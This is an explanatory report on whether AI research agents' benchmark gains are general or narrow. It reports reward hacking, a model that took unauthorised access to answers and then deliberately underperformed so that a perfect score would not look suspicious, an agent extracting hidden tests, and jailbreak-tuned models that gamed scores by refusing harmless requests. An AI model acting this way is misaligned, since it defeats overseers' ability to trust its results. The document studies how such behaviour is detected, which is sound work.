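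Variety in training may explain some of the difference. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to propose that reward-seeking becomes more likely as the training tasks become more diverse. Suppose a model gets 10,000 rewarded attempts, spread evenly over different kinds of task. A habit that helps in only one kind can be strengthened about 1,000 times if there are ten kinds, but only ten times if there are 1,000. Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader rewards, could help in every task, so training can strengthen it up to 10,000 times in both cases. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

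*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. It similarly predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward. This is awkward for capabilities researchers, because varied training is also an obvious way to make a model more generally useful.

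A reward-seeking model's score can still be accurate. If the grader accepts only correct programs, the model has to write correct programs to score well, so the score is good evidence of what the model can do (though perhaps not of what it will do when nothing is grading it). If the grader also accepts some wrong programs, the score can overstate what the model can do. Suppose that a model solves 60% of a set of coding problems, and that gaps in the tests would let a wrong program pass on another 10%. A change to the training recipe that only teaches the model to exploit those gaps raises its score to 70%. Retraining with new seeds will give about 70% again, and so will a hidden test with the same kind of gaps. Somebody has to grade the answers in a different way, for example by reading the programs, to find that the model still solves only 60%.

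### What independent checks caught

Defenders of the robustness argument can point out that the research agents' false gains all failed outside checks, none of which required a new theory of what makes a good model. Epoch's researchers found the repeated runs when they reviewed the agents' work, the shortcuts gave no benefit on BAITBENCH's held-out records, and a simple count revealed the copied verse numbers.

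But these studies can't show how many false gains get past such checks. Prasad and colleagues knew where the shortcuts were because they had planted them, and most copied answers aren't six-digit numbers that a script can count. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, which they could do for a handful of submissions. A laboratory whose agents run thousands of experiments a week couldn't check every result, and would probably check the ones that look suspicious.

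An agent that cheats may lower its score to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A laboratory that examines only surprisingly large gains would miss this kind of cheating.

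Repeated runs are also less independent than they seem if the agents can communicate. In the Quran study, agents read the work of other runs through shared version-control files and left notes in persistent memory for "future runs". If one of these agents were asked to repeat an experiment, it might copy the first run's mistake and appear to confirm the result. A repeat needs a clean environment, and a person or a fixed program should choose the seeds and record every run.

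Hidden tests need similar protection. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR warned that its measurement of Sol's ability depended heavily on how it detected and treated attempts to cheat.

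## Checking whether a gain extends beyond the benchmark that was optimized

An agent can train on clean data, report every run and do well on a hidden test, yet improve only one kind of performance. An agent trying to raise a model's score on multiple-choice science questions, for example, might find data that teaches the model science, or data that teaches it to compare four listed options and reply with a letter. Both would raise the score on new questions of the same kind, so retesting with fresh questions or new random seeds wouldn't show which the model had learned. But only the first would help someone who asks the model an open question about chemistry. A gain can also be limited to one topic or type of task. In PostTrainBench, an agent used its whole budget on function calling, and the resulting model beat Google's own version at that skill.

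### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any practice that uses knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. This differs from contamination, which is training on the test itself, because it requires no leaked questions. A developer might add worked instructions to the pre-training data, rewrite web text as questions and answers, or choose between two collections of text by comparing the benchmark scores they produce. The paper treats these practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but they confound comparisons between a model that was trained on the test task and one that wasn't.

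The researchers compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of pre-training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than earlier ones, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the remaining gap of half a point on each test could easily be chance.

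Training a group of older models on practice material alone also created the gap. These models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than copies without that training. The lead disappeared after both groups were trained further on the same material.

Another experiment suggests that the newer models had learned the multiple-choice format rather than particular questions. Two older tests, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, normally don't show the model a list of options. The scoring program checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. Scored this way, newer models had no clear lead. When the researchers listed the four options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models were well ahead on the same questions. If they had memorised the questions, they should have had some lead in both formats.

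The newer models had improved at picking answers from a list. That is a real skill, but it is much narrower than the scientific knowledge or reasoning ability that people usually take an MMLU score to measure.

A research loop that keeps whatever raises a benchmark score trains on the test task by design. People have done the same by hand. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pre-training data mixtures through extensive comparisons of benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method. The method represents benchmark examples and web documents as points in a shared space, where similar texts lie close together, and scores a sample of documents by their closeness to the benchmark examples. A classifier trained on those scores then predicts them for billions of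 other documents. The selected documents don't have to contain any test questions, so a search for copied questions might find nothing wrong.

To check whether a gain reflects only familiarity with the task, a laboratory could fine-tune the models from the old and new recipes on the same practice material and see whether the new one still leads. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs no separate training data because it trains each model with reinforcement learning at test time. Before this training, models ranked quite differently on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, but afterwards the rankings agreed much better. Giving models the same practice requires extra training for every comparison, though, and would also hide a gain from a recipe meant to teach that task.

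### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Narrow gains would matter less if getting better at one task usually meant getting better at the rest, and benchmark results seem to roughly fit this pattern. Epoch AI compared how models rank on different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and only somewhat lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories.

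The index that Epoch AI uses to rank models relies on this pattern. It places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one numerical scale, as described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to examine how much a single number leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The first sum captured about half of the variation, and the second was only borderline distinguishable from noise. The second was high for models that did well at office and computer-use tasks but badly at vision and the hardest mathematics, and the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models.

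In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that the first component accounted for even more of the variation in newer data, 79.4% across 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks studied. One model can appear several times, at different reasoning settings.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for these correlations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it helps on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Both would produce much the same correlations. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this didn't make its models of that period exceptional at advanced mathematics.

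If the correlation between benchmark scores is contingent, scores rise together because people work on all of them. An automated research agent told to improve one benchmark does only that work, which breaks the correlation that made the benchmark a good guide.

Even if a deep general ability exists, the correlation may be much weaker among the recipes that a loop compares. Write a model's scores on two benchmarks as

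X₁ = G + s₁ and X₂ = G + s₂

where G is general ability and s₁ and s₂ are skills specific to each benchmark, independent of each other and of G and equally variable. The correlation between the scores is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(s)), the ratio that earlier gave the real share of a winning edit's gain, with general ability in place of true gain and specific skills in place of error.

Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of its general ability, G, and an independent skill specific to that benchmark. G varies a great deal across models released over several years. If its standard deviation is 10 points and that of each specific skill is 3, the correlation between two benchmarks is 100/109, or 0.92. But two recipes that differ by one edit produce models with almost the same general ability. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for G and 1 for each specific skill, the correlation is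 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. If these quantities are normally distributed, an edit that gains two points on the first benchmark should be expected to gain only 0.4 on the second.

Real data fit this account. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models from a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly, because models far apart in time rank the same way on almost any test. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half the variation in the general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, split models by period and found that the first component captured 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The second group contained only four models, so the drop may be due to chance. Krakauer also observes that laboratories optimize against known benchmarks,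 which has no counterpart in human intelligence testing, where these methods originated.

Zhu also tried to predict each configuration's score on an omitted benchmark from its other eleven scores. For benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, three factors predicted slightly better than one. The squared error fell by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1, but one factor predicted better with a different family of prediction methods. A single index seems to lose a little information about finished models. Neither this result nor the correlations can show what happens when an agent optimizes one benchmark, so the better evidence comes from loops in which an agent has done so.

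### AIDE²: seven rewrites in eight days

The best evidence for broad gains comes from the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of a research agent. That code controls how the agent searches for solutions, what it remembers and what it puts in its prompts. The experiment tested whether an automated loop can build a better research agent. It didn't test a recipe for training models, because the weights of the system's language models never changed.

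AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a fixed dollar budget, edits the code repeatedly to raise a public score, and submits one solution. The system scores that solution on private data that the agent never sees. Each version of the research agent gets a grade, which is its average private score. In the outer loop, a second agent reads earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best version. The system keeps the rewrite only if its grade is higher. The tasks covered machine-learning engineering, optimization puzzles like those in programming contests, and the software that turns language models into agents. The inner agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer one on Claude Opus 4.7.

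Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

The private scores affected which rewrites were kept. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current best version on the public score. A loop that used only the public score would probably have kept them.

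The rise in the grade is still weak evidence of a general gain. The inner agent couldn't see the private data, but the outer loop chose among nearly a hundred versions by their private grades, so part of the rise could be luck. The final version also fixes one task's scoring script, which had marked every test case as failed whenever a single case crashed. The fix was sensible, but it wouldn't help with any other task.

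Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used for selection. In the table, higher scores are better and the margins are one standard error.

| Benchmark | Original agent | Version 47 | Version 85 (final) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
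| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final version beat the original on all four benchmarks, though on FML-Bench its score was within the margin of error of the human-built agent's. The first three benchmarks contain new tasks of familiar kinds. The fourth, weather forecasting, was a new kind of task, in which the agent had to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting model. Both rewritten versions found the same family of improvements in all three attempts, while the original and human-built agents each came close at most once. This result is impressive, but it comes from only one task.

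Some of the changes had an obvious reason to help everywhere. The original agent copied its whole history into each prompt, which the final version replaced with a short summary. By the end of a run, the final version's prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and shorter prompts save money on any long task. The new code also helped other language models. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final version, higher than the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with the original (1796). On MLE-Bench, however, the new code made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

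Most of the gain outside the optimized benchmark had come by version 47. The system accepted two more rewrites after that, but only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose, so a person watching that score alone would have seen steady progress.

The researchers also ran a test on kernels, small programs that do calculations on a graphics chip. The agent tried to speed up a kernel and could see only how fast it ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a real training run for a small language model or an image model. They counted it as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster in isolation but either kept less than half of that speed-up in training or crashed there. Although the loop had never selected for less reward hacking, the rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% for version 47 and 32% for the final version. The human-built agent's rate was 39%.

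Across the 38 combinations of kernel and training run, the number of failures fell from about 21 to 12, so even the final agent failed in nearly a third of cases. The definition also covers more than cheating, because a kernel can lose its advantage in a larger program for innocent reasons. An agent that found fewer speed-ups to begin with would have a lower rate too. The rate is still a good measure of narrow gains, because it tests each gain where somebody would use it.

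In a self-improving process, the most important gain would be in the ability to find further improvements. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this with what they call the ignition test, in which version 47 and the human-built agent each drove the outer loop three times for 50 steps from the same starting point. Their average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. Version 47 got near its final level after roughly 20 steps and the human-built agent after roughly 40, but the runs were too few and varied too much to show that either agent was better. AIDE² produced an agent that was better at a range of machine-learning and programming tasks, but it is still unknown whether that agent was any better at improving agents.

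### Unseen data from the same task

Hidden tests can check whether a gain carries over to unseen data within the same task, which Srikanth and colleagues call "first-order generalization," or to benchmarks not used in selection, which they call "second-order generalization."

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, released in September 2026, measures the first. It gives agents 29 machine-learning research tasks and 24 hours for each. An agent may submit as often as it likes and gets a validation score every time, but it never sees its score on the hidden test. For each model, Bespoke Labs averages both scores over time and calculates

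relative gap = (V − T) / max(|V|, |T|)

where V is the validation average and T the hidden-test average. An agent with 0.60 on validation and 0.48 on the hidden test has a gap of 20%. The company cautions that a gap doesn't prove overfitting. The hidden data may simply be harder, for example.

On average, the agents' hidden-test scores kept rising throughout the 24 hours, so their progress didn't come only from fitting the validation data. But in one run, where Claude Fable 5.1 was speeding up a language model's text generation, the hidden-test score fell at one point while the best validation score kept improving. Models that submitted more often didn't score higher on the hidden tests; the correlation was weak (−0.26).

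Whether an agent's gains extend to other tasks may depend on how it made them. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's rounds, 55.5% only adjusted the settings of an existing method, compared with 7.0% for Fable 5.1. Settings tuned on one task often suit only that task. In a separate trial on 22 tasks, a one-sentence hint drawn from earlier runs raised Claude Opus 5's hidden-test score from 0.441 to 0.547, while the full research process reached 0.592, so much of the gain came from ideas that fit into a sentence. A hidden test for the original task can't show whether the same hint would help on a different task.

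### One benchmark or several

The clearest evidence of narrow gains comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), which describes the project mentioned earlier in which agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents proposed training methods, trained a small model for about half an hour and received its scores, but never saw any test questions.

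In one experiment, a team of agents tried to improve a model's score on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Two other benchmarks were meant to measure the same weakness. The method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

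Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to help with something harmful. Three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different benchmark, trained and scored 453 methods in total. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. When the researchers tested each team's winner on three measures it hadn't been optimized for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

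A model can easily do well on such a test by refusing more requests of every kind. The researchers checked for this. On two of the benchmarks, the methods that failed the check closed 80.1% and 95.2% of the gap, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. A loop that used one benchmark without this check would have selected the models that failed it.

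In the main experiments, each team had three to five benchmarks from different sources, and the results were much better. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never worked on. The way the scores were combined probably helped. If a method closes fractions c₁ to cₙ of the gap on n benchmarks, its score is the geometric mean

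(c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

and the score is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Suppose one method closes 80%, 5% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, and another closes 25% on each. The ordinary average prefers the first, by 30% to 25%. The geometric mean prefers the second, by 25% to 12.6%.

Gains made late in optimization may not extend beyond the benchmarks, even when several are used. Chen and colleagues took methods from different places on the leaderboard and tested them with Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents new scenarios to provoke the misbehaviour being tested and rates the result from 1 (safe) to 10. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 2.5 and the winner 2.1. For deception, the scores were 7.5, 5.4 and 5.7. The winning methods therefore had higher benchmark scores than the mid-leaderboard ones but similar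 Petri scores. The researchers examined only four methods for each of the two failures, so they present whether late gains are narrow as an open question.

These experiments dealt with misbehaviour in small models. It may be harder to improve capability on one test alone, and in He and colleagues' language-model loop, about two fifths of the gain carried over to other tests. But the comparison between one benchmark and several used the same kind of agents on the same kind of problem, so it is good evidence that the choice of benchmark suite affects how general a gain will be.

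### What a suite has to contain

A gain on a suite is evidence of general improvement only if its benchmarks differ in important ways. For their held-out tests, Chen and colleagues changed the scenario, the subject matter or the format of the task. A capabilities suite should vary all three, and some of its tests should keep the skill and change only the format, as in the experiment with ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Otherwise a loop can raise scores on every benchmark by teaching the model one style of answer.

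The suite also needs a rule, such as a geometric mean, that stops one large gain from hiding several failures. An index over many benchmarks also gives some protection, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores on its own index. Publishing each benchmark's result separately is simpler still.

Some tests should be included to check for losses, and they need enough questions to detect them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability, but they used only 200 instruction-following prompts, too few to detect a fall smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. The method reported for each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour lowered instruction-following scores, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and all ten passed the check. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a fall of 3 points instead of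 12 would take about 16 times as many prompts, or 3,200.

Finally, at least one test should not be used to choose anything, and it should come from a field that the loop has never worked in, as weather forecasting did for AIDE². Such a test doesn't stay independent for long, because it becomes part of the target whenever researchers use its results to decide which recipe to keep. Prasad and colleagues list repeated use of the same held-out data as one way that test information reaches a model, even if nobody leaks a question.

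No suite of this kind can prove that a gain is general. Suppose a suite has ten tests drawn at random from all the tasks people want models to do, and a gain appears on every test. At the usual 95% confidence level, the gain could still be missing from as many as 26% of those tasks. With 30 tests the figure is about 10%. In practice, people don't draw benchmarks at random but write them for tasks they can specify and score, and developers train on the same sorts of task.

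Keeping the tests secret doesn't fully solve this. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, suggests keeping two very different tests hidden, such as one of routine office work and one of new video games, and checking whether models improve on both at once. That would be a sign of general ability, but Burnham concedes that a laboratory might happen to have bought a training environment that closely resembles one of the tests. Burnham advises concluding only that a model can do tasks like those in the benchmark. Epoch's Tom Adamczewski replies that it is very hard to say which tasks are similar enough to count.

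## Checking whether a gain appears in real use

People can check a model by giving it real work and seeing how it does, without having to decide which tasks are alike. This check is slow, and an automated loop is appealing partly because it doesn't wait for such checks. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that a laboratory can't skip this one.

Reed expects AI systems that take over AI research to become better at passing evaluations. He is responding to a common forecast that such systems will soon become better than people at nearly everything without leaving the data centre. He warns readers about the essay's "bombastic claims", but his argument was essentially unchanged when he recorded a narration in August, three months after publication.

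### Practice, data and simulation

Reed writes that a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law, and can still lose at tic-tac-toe. He infers from this unevenness that models get good at whatever they have had the chance to practise. The way developers add skills seems to fit this. Mechanize, which builds practice environments for reinforcement learning, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. That work would be hard to explain if training on one skill improved many others. Reed concedes that he may be underrating how far reinforcement learning generalises, but thinks companies would have demonstrated broader generalisation by now if it existed.

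Reed thinks most jobs lack the material a model would need for practice. People have written a great deal about how to raise money for a company, but there is no archive of the steps founders took and what came of each. He compares training on such text to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write persuasively about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Code is an exception because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour for AI to learn to program, and he thinks most other jobs are in that position now.

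Reed gives two reasons to doubt that a laboratory could simulate the missing practice. First, researchers who can't observe a skill in the world can't tell whether their simulation teaches it. For example, if they want to know whether a new algorithm has made the next model better at winning the US presidency, they have only a score on a "become president" test. The second reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises. Whether a product is any good depends on what millions of people choose to buy, and that information doesn't exist until they choose, so a simulator can't reproduce it, however intelligent it is.

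Reed's account implies that an isolated laboratory's scores would approach superintelligence while the abilities behind them did not extend beyond the laboratory. He does expect superintelligence, but through slow and expensive use of AI across the economy.

### Missing data and missing evaluation

Reed makes two distinct claims here, that the model has nothing to learn from and that nobody can tell whether it has learned.

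A reliable test can make up for missing data. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games because the rules determine who has won, so the program could produce its own practice by playing itself. But even a large dataset doesn't remove the need for a test. A company might have a million recorded sales calls and not know which of them caused a sale. A model trained on those calls would learn to sound like a salesperson, but the company couldn't tell whether an edit had made the model more persuasive or just more fluent.

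For a research loop, missing evaluation is therefore a more serious problem than missing data. The loop keeps whatever scores better, and if that score measures the wrong thing, extra data only helps the loop raise it faster. Reed's point about markets combines the two claims, since customers' purchases provide both examples to learn from and a test of whether the model has learned.

### Code that passed its tests

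Software offers the best check on the claim about evaluation, because a person can still decide whether to accept a change to a program after it passes the tests. METR (2026) used this to examine SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI abandoned partly because its tests reject some correct solutions. METR looked for the opposite fault, where the tests pass changes that a project's maintainers would reject.

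Four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The changes addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers which were which.

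The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though all of them had originally been accepted into the project. Reviewers evidently often disagree about borderline work. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After that adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The gap was 35 points before the adjustment. Even after it, roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project.

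Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem. Others fixed it but broke something else, or worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR also converted the results into the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers.

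Reed cites this study as a sign that scores can rise even when no more changes are fit to merge. He calls the graders AI, but they are ordinary software tests. The evidence partly supports him over short periods. The maintainers reviewed 51 passing changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60 from Claude Opus 4, but the share of all problems with an acceptable solution barely rose because many of the extra passes were poorly written. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the number of passing changes rose only from 60 to 63, and the improvement was mostly in code quality. An automated research loop that used only the test score would have overestimated the first improvement and nearly missed the second.

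Over the whole period, though, acceptance rose as well. It rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5). When METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a real gap. So the tests greatly overstated how much acceptable work the models could do, but it is much less clear that they overstated how fast the models were improving.

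METR doesn't claim the models couldn't have passed review. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after the maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made it easier for the AI-written changes to pass. All five models are also old now.

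### Whether people can tell

The robustness argument depends on a false gain becoming obvious once someone uses the model. An early trial by METR gives a reason to doubt this. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

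The slowdown was measured with older models, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but the developers' misjudgment of it may persist with newer ones. They were skilled people doing familiar work, and after about 15 tasks each they still thought AI had sped them up. The researchers also asked economists and machine-learning experts for forecasts, and these were even less accurate. The economists predicted time savings of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%.

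Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (uncertainty range: 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect. METR considers the figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger.

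Time saved is also a narrow measure of the benefit. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display that would never have been worth building by hand, and comparing times would make that look like a huge saving. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they were creating with AI, instead of how much faster they were working. Value is closer to what matters, but this measure depends on the same kind of self-report that was inaccurate in 2025.

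A newer study design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random, and spent eight hours trying to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design comes much closer to testing whether a better-scoring model helps people more than the one before it, which is the question for a research loop. In this pilot it did, on a task where success can be measured by timing the script.

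Clear tasks like these may become harder to find. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research depends on are also getting harder to measure.

### Writing the maintainer's judgement down

Review by maintainers is far too slow for a loop that tries a hundred edits a night. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to capture their judgement in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark, for which more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They listed criteria for a good solution and marked some as blockers, meaning they would reject a change that failed any of them. A solution scores zero if it fails a blocker, and otherwise gets a weighted total of the criteria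 it meets.

Programs do most of the checks that can be automated. For example, they run the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. Those tests should fail, because a test that passes on the faulty code can't be detecting the fault. A language model judges more subjective qualities, such as readability. Each task's author also tries to get a bad solution past the checks, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might.

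One task shows what this adds to ordinary tests. Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, but it sent only the first line of a long warning that way and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. The result looked identical on screen, but the message would split in two if somebody later changed where the function sends its warnings. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker.

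Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the version released in October, which has larger tasks with 43% more blockers, many of them about thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in another place, the agent should fix both. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set the best score in November, 49.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, though Carbon ran at only a medium reasoning setting.

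A score of 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 49.1% of the changes. At least 49.1% of solutions must clear the blockers, because a solution that clears them can still lose points on other criteria. If such solutions earn 90% of the points on average, about 55% clear the blockers. It is also unclear how well people would score. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference answer differs from the change the project merged, so some accepted human work might fail too.

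FrontierCode predicts what maintainers would decide, but no maintainer reviews the agent's solution. A loop could learn to exploit FrontierCode's criteria, as it could any others. To find out how accurate the predictions are, someone would have to show real maintainers a sample of high-scoring changes, as METR did.

The move to version 2.0 gives a partial check of its own, because Cognition tested the same models on both versions.

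| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 |

Cognition announced in September that its own model, SWE-2, had come within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on version 1.1 at 64% lower cost (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). On version 2.0, SWE-2's score fell by more than half, and its gap with GPT-6 Astra grew from 3.3 points to 18.9. This suggests that the gain on version 1.1 was false.

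But Cognition made SWE-2 by applying reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, so the gain from that training is the difference between the two models' scores. It was 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 points on version 2.0. Points on the harder version aren't strictly comparable with points on the easier one, and Cognition both wrote the two versions and trained the model. Still, the gain seems to have held up on version 2.0, although the claim that SWE-2 had nearly caught up with the leading models did not. There was an early sign of this in Cognition's September results, where SWE-2 scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, another coding benchmark, against 55.8% for Fable 5.1.

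### Problems with no answer to copy

Reed wrote in May that if companies' models could learn skills broadly, the companies would already have shown it. Since then, their models have gone from solving mathematics test problems to answering questions that mathematicians could not answer.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Taken alone, this result could fit Reed's account, because laboratories had more than a year to train on similar problems.

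The results that followed in October are harder to fit. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One was that the work needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero must grow essentially with the square of the list's length. The new method reduces the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, presents a core algorithm that an internal Claude model found with no human input. OpenAI's refutation included a proof that a computer had checked line by line.

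Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems about black holes before its release. The model also took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The proof was already known, so this second result is evidence of skill but not of discovery.

No training set contained the answers to the open problems. In computer science, the existing literature was even misleading, because researchers had based many results on the assumption that these hypotheses were true. A model that only repeated what it had read would have assumed the same. The models had gone beyond answering benchmark questions and done research that specialists wanted.

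The research results can't show how much of any particular FrontierMath gain carried over to real use. They came from internal models, which may not be the ones that saturated the benchmark, and companies announce the problems their models solve without saying how many they tried.

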